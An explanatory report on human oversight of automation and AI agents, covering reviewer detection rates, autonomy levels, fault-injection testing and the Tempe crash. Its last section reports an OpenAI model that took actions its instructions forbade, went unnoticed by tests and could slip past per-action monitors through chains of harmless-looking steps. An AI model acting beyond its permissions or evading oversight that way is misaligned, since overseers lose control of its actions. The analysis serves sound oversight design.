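The hints in that experiment were very easy to use, so the models had little need to write about them. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, used clues that took some work in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, its reasoning nearly always showed that it had used it. Displayed reasoning may therefore be a better guide on problems that a model can't solve without writing out the steps.

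Newer models have replaced those in these experiments, so the percentages probably don't describe current systems. The tests also measured what the reasoning contained, not whether a person reading it would catch more errors. A designer who wants to use displayed reasoning as a safeguard needs to measure both.

### Whether transparency keeps people in the loop

A reviewer who has to approve each recommendation is formally in the loop whether the display is sparse or full, but transparency can change how useful that approval is. A fuller display often makes people approve more of the advice in less time. This is an improvement when the advice is correct, but the vehicle experiments found no reliable change in either direction when it was wrong.

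On average, people in those experiments became better at judging advice and caught about as many errors as before, so it would be wrong to say that transparency generally makes people careless. But an organisation can't assume that making a system more transparent will make its reviewers more careful. They may become faster and more confident without any change in d.

None of these experiments let people stop reviewing altogether, so they can't show whether transparency makes people more willing to hand over full control. Transparency plausibly could, since it raised trust in several of the experiments. But trust has been a poor predictor of what people do, and a user who sees a system's mistakes more clearly might decide to keep reviewing its actions.

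The most promising displays give people something specific to check against independent information, and put it where they are already looking. The thunderstorm example does this by letting the user compare one number with the map. A paragraph explaining why vehicle 1 is a good choice would also count as transparency, but it would give the user more reasons to agree without any way to find out that the program was wrong about the thunderstorm.

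## Choosing an arrangement when the factors conflict

An error by a robot in space can ruin a mission, which is a good reason to have a person check its actions. But the robot may be so far away that the check would come too late. Smith, Mott and Williams, in *Robot, Take the Joystick*, interviewed five professionals from different space companies about such conflicts. One described a mission in which signals took an hour or more but each operation lasted only a few minutes, so the spacecraft had to do everything by itself. Another thought failures were costly enough to justify having people on the ground confirm what a satellite had detected. A third planned to rely heavily on human control at first and automate more once early missions had supplied data.

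Adding a person could also make things worse. One company let people abort its system's operations so that they would trust it more, although an abort at the wrong time could put the whole operation at higher risk. In the loss formula, this option has a high K, the loss from a wrong override. The five interviews show that experienced people weigh the same factors differently, but they can't establish which of these choices were right.

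### Arrangements between the extremes

A person can do something between approving everything and leaving the machine alone. The main options make quite different demands:

| Arrangement | Time the person needs | Skill the person needs | Information the person needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | A full review every time, while the action waits | Judging one proposal | The proposal, and independent evidence to check it against |
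| Approve a plan | One longer review before the work starts | Foreseeing how the steps could go wrong | Every step, and what the system will do if a step fails |
| Veto within a time limit | Enough to spot an error before the limit | Fast recognition | The time left, and the few facts most likely to reveal an error |
| Supervise and interrupt | Continuous attention, or an alarm that leaves time to act | Doing the task by hand, or stopping it safely | The current state and the system's next action |
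| Review afterwards | Hours or days, if the harm can wait | Tracing errors and repairing them | A full record, and a way to undo each action |

Approving a plan saves a lot of time, but the reviewer sees only errors already in the plan. If half of a system's errors come from bad plans and half from carrying out good plans badly, a reviewer who rejects 80% of the bad plans catches only 40% of all errors.

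Reviewing afterwards only limits how long an error stands, so it's nearly useless for an action that does all its harm at once.

An organisation can combine these arrangements. A programmer might approve an agent's plan, interrupt it if the work goes badly and review the finished code.

### Three worked cases

A person is worth including when the loss they prevent, pdC, is greater than the loss they add, h + (1 − p)fK. All the values below are assumptions chosen to show how the factors interact.

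| | Drug-order check | Emergency braking | Reversible code edit | Irreversible step in the same coding task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation's error rate (p) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Cost of an uncorrected error (C) | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Share of errors the person catches (d) | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Share of correct decisions wrongly overridden (f) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
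| Cost of a wrong override (K) | 50 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of review and delay (h) | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss prevented | 25 | 1 | 0.30 | 60 |
| Loss added | 4.99 | 4.99 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Net gain from the person | 20.01 | −3.99 | −0.71 | 58.99 |

In the drug-order check, a program proposes a dose and a pharmacist approves it. She has time to look up the patient's weight and other medicines, so she catches half of the program's errors. She would be worth including even if she caught only a little over 10% of them.

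Emergency braking is just as serious, and only d differs. A driver asked to approve the braking would almost always answer too late, as the time test showed for warnings that come seconds before a crash. The table's K of 50 favours the driver, because cancelling correct braking could do as much harm as failing to brake. If K were 5,000, including the driver would lose 102 per decision.

The programmer catches a larger share of errors than the pharmacist does, but checking a reversible edit isn't worthwhile. A wrong edit costs 10 to fix, and review costs 1 but prevents a loss of only 0.30. If one step in the same task deletes a customer database that has no backup, the same programmer prevents a loss of 60 by reviewing it.

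Suppose the task has 99 reversible edits and one irreversible step. These are the results for the whole task:

| What the programmer approves | Net gain per task |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Everything | −11.25 |
| Only the irreversible step | 58.99 |

Having the programmer approve every action is worse than having them approve none, even though they review the dangerous step as carefully as before. The organisation should therefore set the person's role for each action rather than for the whole system.

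Someone still has to work out which actions need approval. If a rule catches 90% of the irreversible steps and wrongly flags 2% of the reversible ones, the average gain is still about 52 per task, but one in ten irreversible steps goes ahead without review. Whether a step is reversible can also depend on circumstances. For example, deleting a file is reversible only if a backup exists.

In the drug-order case, a timed veto reduces the value of the pharmacist's review. Suppose the program sends each order after five minutes unless she objects, and she can review only 70% of the orders in that time. Her review is then worth an average of 14.01 per order instead of 20.01. Holding the remaining orders until she reviews them would be better unless the delay did more than 20.01 of harm per order. It might do that much harm if the order is an antibiotic for a patient with a dangerous infection,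 but is unlikely to if the order is a vitamin tablet.

### Letting the level change during use

The right role for an action can also change while someone is working. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) calls automation "flexible autonomy" when its level can change over time. In adaptive automation the system changes its own level, and in adaptable automation the user sets it. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* adds a mixed arrangement, in which the person and the computer can each suggest a change for the other to approve.

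An adaptive system needs a trigger. *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) lists four basic kinds, which designers can combine: an event in the task, the person's performance, physiological measurements, and a model that predicts how the person is coping. An event such as an incoming attack is easy to program if the designers foresee it, but it doesn't show whether the particular operator needs help.

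Parasuraman and colleagues tested a performance trigger on 16 young adults in simulated five-minute reconnaissance missions. The participants identified targets for a drone, directed a ground robot past obstacles, answered radio messages and watched a map for units that had moved. In the static condition, a program always took over target identification halfway through the mission. In the adaptive condition, it took over then only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the changes on the map.

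| | No automation | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed in the second half | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly in the second half | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload, as participants rated it from 1 to 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Automating one task clearly helped people with the others. Adaptive automation had a statistically significant advantage over static automation for the map changes and the workload, and Parasuraman and colleagues took this as support for adaptive automation.

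But the two conditions were almost the same, because the adaptive program took over in 60 of the 64 missions, at the same halfway point as the static one. Even if participants in the other four missions had gone from noticing no changes to noticing all of them, the average would have risen by only about 6 percentage points, but it rose by 15. Withholding help from people who didn't need it therefore can't explain most of the difference. The experiment is much better evidence for automating target identification than for making that automation adaptive.

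Automation can also be badly timed. In a 2013 experiment, 60 students operated a simulated ground robot while watching a video feed for threats and a map for changes. The map task alternated between easy and hard. Some students had an aid that sounded whenever the map changed, and others had one that drove the robot. In some missions the aid was on throughout. In others it followed the difficulty of the map task with a three-minute delay, because a real system would need time to detect a change in workload.

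The students noticed 51.5% of map changes with the constant aid and 45.5% with the adaptive one, although they spotted slightly more threats with the adaptive one (75% against 71%). The difficulty usually changed every six minutes, so a three-minute delay left the aid on for half the time in both hard and easy periods. An aid switched on at random would have matched the difficulty equally well. The result is therefore evidence against slow triggers, but only weak evidence about well-timed ones.

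The kind of help mattered more than its timing. Students noticed about 64% of map changes with the sound on and 44% with it off. Automating the driving, which was not the part of the job that had become harder, raised the figure by only about 3 percentage points.

Results are more favourable across a wider set of studies. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) pooled experiments from 2000 to 2025 and found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. It also warns that people may lose trust, focus too narrowly or lose skill if a performance trigger is badly timed or hard to understand, and recommends that they be able to override a change quickly.

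### When the user sets the level

Adaptable automation avoids the problem of guessing what the person needs, but users can misjudge their own performance and workload, according to *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support* (2022). The same paper cites a finding that adaptable automation improved overall performance only to a limited extent. Tatasciore and colleagues similarly found that letting people choose how much information to see made them no more accurate than a fixed display did.

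One experiment compared the two approaches using a simulated industrial process that 36 people ran for four hours, partly in loud noise. Some set the level of automation themselves, while for others either an event or their own performance triggered the change. None of the three arrangements clearly produced better performance. People who set the level themselves managed the process more actively and felt more confident, while those with the performance trigger reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety. Given no clear difference in performance, the adaptable version has a practical advantage because nobody has to design and test a trigger.

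A 2025 experiment tested which levels of automation people prefer when the automation is unreliable. The 45 participants did several tasks at once, including a tracking task that involved keeping a moving target centred. They worked for six minutes at each of five levels, from fully manual to fully automatic. The automation of the tracking task was 50%, 70% or 99% reliable, depending on the participant's group. After each level, participants said which level they would have switched to if they could have chosen.

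When the system failed consistently, participants preferred less automation, even though that may have meant performing worse. Performance was higher at higher levels of automation, and the researchers found no sign that this benefit depended on the system's reliability.

The experiment can't settle this because the participants never got the level they asked for. An indicator also signalled every failure. In a job where failures happen without any signal, an operator with unreliable automation could have much better reasons to prefer manual control.

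### Sharing control or handing it back and forth

Adaptive and adaptable systems usually pass a task between the person and the machine, which engineers call traded control. For example, a driver and a car with adaptive cruise control trade control of the car's speed. In shared control, the person and the machine do the same task at the same time. In a car with haptic (touch-based) shared control, the computer applies gentle forces to the steering wheel, which the driver can follow or resist.

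In *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (2022), de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink present a debate in which Abbink argues for shared control as long as drivers remain responsible when the automation fails. He says drivers who keep their hands on the wheel can feel what the computer is about to do and correct it without switching it off. He cites a 2008 simulator study in which a sensor failed without warning just before a curve. The drivers who shared control stayed in their lane, but every driver who had handed over control left the road.

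De Winter replies that such failures are rare and that the everyday benefits of sharing are tiny. In one simulator study on a narrow road, shared control reduced the car's average distance from the lane centre from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres, while average speed rose from 105.7 to 113.3 km/h. Shared control also lets the driver's own mistakes continue to affect the car.

To show how much these mistakes could matter, de Winter uses an experiment on steering around a pedestrian in an emergency. He assumes that the automation steers correctly in 99% of emergencies and into oncoming traffic in the other 1%:

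| Who steers | Expected collisions in 1,000 emergencies |
|---|---|
| Automation alone | 10 |
| Driver and automation, with strong guidance | 55 |
| Driver and automation, with weak guidance | 228 |

The automation is wrong in only 10 of these emergencies, so at least 45 of the 55 collisions with strong guidance, and at least 218 of the 228 with weak guidance, must happen while the computer is steering correctly and the driver isn't. When the automation did steer wrongly, fewer people crashed with shared control. According to de Winter, automation alone would still do better overall even if it were right only 75% of the time.

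Each side chose an example that favours its view. The sensor fails at about the worst possible moment, and the emergency steering leaves the driver almost no time to do anything useful. Petermeijer accuses both colleagues of picking convenient results and proposes that the right choice depends on how complex the surroundings are.

On a simple road, the car can usually request a takeover well in advance, and drivers with plenty of time make few mistakes. Mercedes-Benz, for example, restricted an early hands-off system to certain motorway sections and speeds up to 60 km/h so that it could give ten seconds' notice. In city traffic, the amount of notice is unpredictable, so the driver must always be ready. De Winter and colleagues conclude that traded control works better at low complexity and shared control at medium complexity. In very complex traffic, even shared control has to give way to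 manual driving.

The conclusion fits the time test and the worked cases. Emergency braking is complicated to engineer, but the decision is simple, since a crash is imminent and braking hard is nearly always right. That makes it suitable for full automation, even in a car where the driver and the system share the steering.

However, the curves of performance against complexity are hypothetical, and few experiments have compared sharing and trading side by side. In one such experiment, on a test track, the automation steered too close to a parked car. Drivers with traded control took over, which switched the automation off. Drivers with shared control could correct the path with the automation still on, but felt the wheel push back. The drivers preferred shared control, but this doesn't show that it reduces crashes. Petermeijer also points out that there is little evidence that keeping drivers'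 hands on the wheel keeps their minds on the road.

### Roles for the users of AI agents

Software agents raise the same choice over much longer tasks. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels of autonomy by the user's role. They argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is, because a developer can require even a very capable agent to ask before every action. They illustrate this by giving the same agent the same request at each level, to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

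| Level and user's role | What the user controls | What happens in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The whole workflow; the agent acts only on request or after approval | The user does the research, and the agent suggests searches and summarises reports |
| 2. Collaborator | A shared plan; the user can edit the agent's work or take it over | The agent reads the reports, and the user analyses the data |
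| 3. Consultant | Feedback and direction, but perhaps no way to take over | The user comments on the plan, and the agent rewrites it |
| 4. Approver | Chosen actions, and problems the agent can't solve alone | The agent asks for a password or for approval of the report's format |
| 5. Observer | An emergency off-switch | The agent delivers a finished report |

The term "consultant" can cause confusion because it refers to the user on Feng's scale, where the agent takes the initiative, but to the AI on another scale, where the AI contributes only when a person calls on it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents the two scales side by side. Anyone buying a "consultant-level" agent should ask whether the consultant is the user or the AI.

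The approver role suits the coding case well because the agent can make reversible edits by itself and ask before it deletes the database. The web edition from the Knight First Amendment Institute recommends this level for tasks with many low-stakes decisions, and would let the user list in advance which actions need approval. It leaves open whether agents can reliably recognise consequential actions, whether users will approve requests without reading them, and whether an agent with goals contrary to the user's could exploit that inattention.

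The drug-order check is harder to place. Feng and colleagues recommend the operator role for high-stakes work that needs expertise, and pharmacy work fits that description. But a program that prepares every order by itself for the pharmacist to sign makes her an approver and still gives her the chance to catch half the errors. If somebody leaves drug orders off the list of actions that need approval, she is still officially an approver but prevents none of the loss, so the contents of the list matter more in this case than the level.

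During emergency braking, the driver's role is closest to that of an observer. The web edition accepts that full autonomy may be justified where involving the user would make the result worse, as it would here. Yet the same driver is an operator when choosing the route and may share control of the steering, so no single level describes the car.

This is a problem for rules that assign one level to a whole agent. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five roles and calls for stricter governance at higher levels. Feng and colleagues propose certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with particular tools in a particular environment. Either could help a buyer or regulator see roughly how independently an agent acts. But an agent that can earn money after one simple approval may be about as risky as one that needs no approval, as the web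 edition points out. A certificate would be more informative if it also listed the irreversible actions the agent can take and the person's role in each.

### Which combinations researchers have tested

The worked cases combine time, severity, skill and information in one calculation, but most experiments vary only one or two of these. Some have varied conditions together:

| What varied | Experiment | Evidence about errors caught |
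|---|---|---|
| Who has authority, and the display, with little time | Simulated engine failures during take-off | Accuracy of decisions overall |
| Reliability and transparency | Unmanned-vehicle missions with sparse or full displays | Wrong advice rejected |
| Severity and kind of aid | A virtual platform at two heights | None, because the aids were always right |
| Earlier failure and length of the run of successes | The simulated life-support system | Wrong diagnoses caught |
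| Level of automation and reliability | The 2025 experiment with 45 participants | None reported, and an indicator announced failures |

Surveys can easily combine more factors. In *Adapt and Overcome*, 103 people judged how much autonomy an AI teammate should have in ten written scenarios about responding to incidents. The researchers concluded that autonomy could depend on how predictable the team's work is at each stage and how far it follows formal procedures. Written scenarios can show what people would accept, but they don't test whether a person would catch an error in time.

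None of the experiments described here varied time, experience, severity and transparency together. The coding-agent data cover months of use but don't measure how many errors users missed. The breast-screening trial studied expert radiologists on a task where errors can cause severe harm, but it didn't vary how long they had or how much the AI showed them. The advice to give a rushed but experienced operator a clearer display when the stakes are high is therefore an inference from separate studies.

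Such inferences can easily go wrong. Suppose that hurry and a poor display would each, on its own, cut the pharmacist's detection rate from 0.5 to 0.2. If both make her miss the same errors, her rate with both problems is still 0.2, and including her gains 5.01 per order. If each independently cuts her rate to 40% of what it would otherwise be, her rate with both is 0.08, and including her loses 0.99 per order. The hospital couldn't determine which case applies from separate studies of hurry and displays, even if both studies were perfectly accurate.

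## Testing whether the person can do the job assigned

A hospital that wants to know how many of its program's errors a hurried pharmacist catches has to measure it, using its own pharmacists, program and workload. The test has five steps:

1. Collect cases with known right answers.
2. Run the person alone, the system alone and both together on comparable cases.
3. During the joint run, insert known faults into the system's output at about the rate at which it really fails.
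4. Record the detection rate, the wrong overrides and the time from each fault to its correction.
5. Repeat the test after users have had months of experience with the system.

Testing the program alone shows what the hospital would lose by removing the pharmacist, and testing the pharmacist alone helps explain a poor result when they work together. Suppose she corrects only 8 of 20 wrong doses when the program proposes them, but gets 18 of 20 similar cases right by herself. She knows enough to catch most errors, so the hospital should look at her workload, the display or her trust in the program. If she also gets only 8 right by herself, she needs better training or information, and telling her to be more careful won't help.

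She would recognise a case she had already solved, so she needs different cases in each run, assigned at random. The inserted faults should resemble the program's real mistakes, including the plausible ones. Past errors are a good source. The software must withdraw any inserted fault that she approves, so that no patient gets the wrong dose. Testing a driver or pilot usually requires a simulator.

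A test should count a correction only if it comes before the harm. For a person on the loop, who supervises the automation and steps in when needed, the test also has to include long periods without faults, because a fault ten minutes into a shift doesn't show whether that person would notice one in the third hour.

### How many faults to insert

The precision of a measured detection rate depends on the number of faults in the test. For 95% confidence, the number needed is about

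n = 1.96² × d(1 − d)/e²

where d is the detection rate and e is the margin of error. The worst case is a d of 0.5, because d(1 − d) is largest there. For a margin of 10 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.25/0.01, or about 96 faults.

If the system fails once in 1,000 decisions, a realistic test with 96 faults takes about 96,000 decisions. At 30 seconds each, that is 800 hours, or 20 working weeks for one reviewer.

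A much smaller test may be enough to decide whether to keep the reviewer. With the illustrative values used earlier, the break-even detection rate was about 20%. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 faults has a true detection rate of roughly 40% to 80%, all of which is above break-even.

Comparing two tests takes more faults than measuring the catch rate in one. If reviewers catch 60% of 96 faults in January and 50% of another 96 in July, the drop could easily be due to chance. The drop would have to be about 14 points to be statistically significant.

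The formula also assumes that the results are independent, which is doubtful if the reviewers differ a lot in skill. Testing eight reviewers on 12 faults each gives a fair estimate of the team's average, but the margin of error for each reviewer is about 28 percentage points. A team with a good average may include somebody who catches almost nothing.

### Why rare faults are a problem for the test

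Inserting faults more often makes the test much shorter:

| Inserted fault rate | Decisions needed for 96 faults | Review time at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 96,000 | 800 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 9,600 | 80 hours |
| 1 in 20 | 1,920 | 16 hours |

But people who meet a fault every ten minutes have a reason to keep looking, so the shorter test probably overstates the detection rate. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official report on the Uber death in Tempe, Arizona, cites research from 1982 that found people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. Similarly, in the vehicle experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, people with the fuller display rejected less of the wrong advice when it came from the more reliable program.

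Even that program failed far more often than once in 1,000 decisions. Laboratory experiments may therefore overstate detection rates for very reliable systems. However, the length of the successful run made no significant difference in Manzey's experiment, although even the longest run was short.

A large organisation can avoid the compromise. Twenty reviewers can do 800 hours of reviewing in one week, and these hours needn't be extra work if the software mixes the faults into ordinary cases. A single reviewer can do the same over 20 weeks. If the real error rate is also one in 1,000, the inserted faults double the number that reviewers see, but faults remain rare.

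An organisation that can't wait for enough faults to occur at the normal rate could test reviewers at two higher rates. If they catch 80% of faults when 1 in 20 cases is faulty but 65% when 1 in 100 is, they will probably catch less than 65% at a normal rate of 1 in 1,000. The size of that further drop would be a guess, so it would be safer to treat 65% as an upper limit.

### What an approval rate can't show

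Managers often look at how many of the system's proposals a reviewer approves, because the software already records that number. But a reviewer who approves 1,000 proposals in a row isn't necessarily inattentive. If the system is wrong once in 1,000 times on average, there is a 37% chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) that a batch of 1,000 contains no errors, and a perfect reviewer would then approve every proposal.

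A lower approval rate doesn't prove that the reviewer is paying attention. Someone who rejected 5% of proposals at random would catch only 5% of the errors and hold up 5% of the correct proposals.

The time spent on each approval can give more evidence of whether the person is checking. Someone who approves a ten-page contract in two seconds hasn't read it. A long review is weaker evidence of a careful check, since most of the people who missed the wrong diagnosis in Manzey's experiment had opened every reading they needed.

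### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper, Dell'Acqua compared people alone, AI alone and the two together, and varied the quality of the AI. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications described real people who had taken an international skills test, so he knew how good each one was at mathematics.

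The recruiters reviewed the first four applications without AI. Three groups then got AI recommendations, while the fourth continued without them. Dell'Acqua told the recruiters how accurate their AI was, and gave feedback on the first 12 decisions so they could learn when to trust it. The main results come from the last 32 decisions, when recruiters got no feedback. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy.

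These figures allow for differences between the recruiters in each group:

| AI's accuracy alone | Accuracy of the recruiter's decisions | Agreement with the AI | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | | 20.2 seconds |
| About 75% | 75.4% | 53% | 30.2 seconds |
| About 85% | 74.4% | 74% | 18.8 seconds |
| Over 99% | 84.8% | 85% | 18.8 seconds |

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent much less time on each application than those with the 75% AI, which Dell'Acqua calls "falling asleep at the wheel". But they spent about as long as recruiters with no AI, so the weaker AI may instead have made people work harder. His other measure of effort, how often recruiters clicked to see more of an application, did not differ significantly.

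The effect on accuracy is much less certain, because the difference between 75.4% and 74.4% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua also used a 10-point score that gave more credit for confident correct answers and less for confident wrong ones. Recruiters with the weaker AI scored slightly higher (about 7.4 against 7.2), at the edge of statistical significance. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a later summary from the HBS AI Institute, calls the results "clear and striking", which is too strong for the accuracy result.

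Dell'Acqua explains the idea with a simple model. A reviewer gains 1 for a correct decision and loses C by checking, which always reveals the right answer. So the reviewer checks only if the chance that the AI is wrong is greater than C. Suppose C is 0.1. If the AI has a 15% chance of being wrong on a case, the reviewer checks and gets it right. If a better AI has only an 8% chance of being wrong, the reviewer accepts its answer, and accuracy falls from 100% to 92%.

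Real recruiters still make mistakes when they check an AI's recommendations. Without help, they were right 72% of the time, less often than either imperfect AI. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, makes this the main objection to the usual lesson. Recruiters with the 85% AI would have been 11 percentage points more accurate if they had accepted all its recommendations, so an employer concerned only with accuracy should remove them rather than try to keep them attentive. This matches the broader finding that people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone.

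The published figures also allow a rough estimate of d and f, which Dell'Acqua does not report. Because each decision was yes or no, a recruiter who disagreed with a wrong recommendation was always right. For every 100 recommendations, the results come out at about these numbers:

| AI's accuracy alone | Errors the recruiters corrected | Correct answers they spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| About 75% | 24 of 25 | 23 of 75 |
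| About 85% | 8 of 15 | 18 of 85 |

The figure of 24 of 25 seems too high for people who were right 72% of the time on their own, and it depends on the AI's accuracy on the last 32 applications being exactly 75%. Still, the detection rate seems to have been much lower with the better AI. Recruiters with the weaker AI also overrode so many correct answers that their extra work gained almost nothing. If missing a good candidate and interviewing a bad one are about equally bad, neither group was worth including.

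Collins also questions what caused the differences. Dell'Acqua told one group that its AI performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and the other that its AI performed "well" and made "some mistakes". The recruiters may have reacted to these words rather than to the 10-point difference in accuracy. If so, an organisation could describe a good system more cautiously instead of buying a worse one. Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, but is more optimistic about the effect on time.

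### How supervision failed in Tempe

Uber's operator in Tempe had to watch the road and the automation, keep her hands over the wheel and foot over the brake, record unusual events on a tablet, and take control in an emergency. Until about five months before the crash, a second employee in the passenger seat had recorded the events. Uber then gave that job to the operator behind the wheel so that it could run more cars. The NTSB concluded that this increased the demands on the operator and removed a safeguard.

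The car's software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second in case of a false alarm, and expected the operator to act during that second, but the software did not warn her that the second had begun. When it ended, the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because the braking it was allowed to use could not prevent the collision.

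An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would have been too late for the operator to stop the car. The car had detected the pedestrian more than four seconds earlier, but the tablet, which showed the route and the car's movement, gave no alert in that time. Uber's arrangement therefore depended on the operator seeing the pedestrian herself.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin responding in time to prevent the crash. This operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor oversight of its operators as a contributing cause.

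A camera in the car filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos, usually only after someone reported a violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its rule against using phones. It kept records of violations but not of checks that found nothing, so nobody could tell what share of checks had found a violation. Investigators found no evidence that Uber had ever reviewed this operator's videos. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself and had recently received an award for her performance.

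Uber tested operators during their training, which included motorised dummies that played pedestrians on a closed course. Trainees there expect something to appear, so passing shows that they can respond to a pedestrian, but not that they will still be watching after dozens of uneventful trips. Reviewing the videos would have revealed the phone use, but it wouldn't have measured how many hazards operators missed while facing the road.

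Automatic braking might have been a better safeguard in the last few seconds. Uber had switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, its braking system avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the system might have done less well on the road.

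### Signs that the arrangement should change

A test result applies to the system, people and conditions in the test. An organisation should decide in advance what would make it test again or change the person's role:

| Sign | How to find it | A reasonable first response |
|---|---|---|
| New conditions | Compare current cases with those in the test | Require approval for unfamiliar cases and test again |
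| Falling detection | Keep inserting faults | Reduce the workload or add an independent check |
| Unpractised skill | Have people do the task without the system at intervals | Schedule regular manual work |
| Actions outside the authorised scope | Compare the system's actions with its permissions | Pause the system and investigate |

Requiring human approval makes sense under new conditions only if reviewers understand the new cases and have enough time to judge them. Otherwise the organisation may have to limit where the system operates. Reviewers' ability to do the whole job needs a separate test, because someone who catches errors well may still be unable to take over when the system fails. The Polish doctors' unaided results and coders' growing use of auto-approval are reasons to repeat the tests of both reviewing and unaided work after launch.

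A drop in a reviewer's detection rate is easy to confuse with bad luck. If a reviewer normally catches 60% of faults and sees ten inserted faults a month, acting whenever the reviewer catches four or fewer would lead to a false alarm about one month in six. Acting only at three or fewer would reduce false alarms to about one month in 18. If the reviewer's true rate fell to 30%, the stricter limit would still reveal the change in about two-thirds of months.

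For actions outside the authorised scope, one serious incident may be enough. The reviewer's past detection rate covers only the kinds of error the system made before, so it is weak evidence of what the reviewer would catch if the system began doing something else.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work by itself for long periods. In limited internal use, it sometimes took actions that its instructions or restrictions did not allow. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behaviour, and the company paused access.

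Some of the safeguards judged one action at a time, but a series of actions that each look acceptable can lead to something the user would never have approved. A reviewer who catches most bad single actions could therefore still miss most bad plans. An organisation testing someone who supervises such a model needs to insert whole faulty sequences of actions, which takes far longer than inserting single wrong answers.

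During the pause, OpenAI built new tests from the failures and trained the model to follow instructions better over long periods. It also added a monitor that follows the work throughout and can stop the work until the user decides whether to continue. OpenAI restored limited access after replaying a small set of the earlier situations with these safeguards.

After the Tempe crash, Uber had stopped testing on public roads for nine months. It then resumed on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, with two people in the car and a camera that detected when the driver looked away. Both companies gave their systems less freedom than before, which limits the harm if the new safeguards also fail.

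OpenAI's account is better evidence for pausing and returning gradually than for the new safeguards. OpenAI reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that the ones they missed were of low severity, but it gives no detection rate. The model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays, so some replays may not have tested the safeguards at all. OpenAI has since adjusted the monitor to interrupt users less often without weakening it. Fewer false alarms should make users take the remaining alerts more seriously, but each adjustment could let more errors through, so OpenAI would need to measure detection again after each one.
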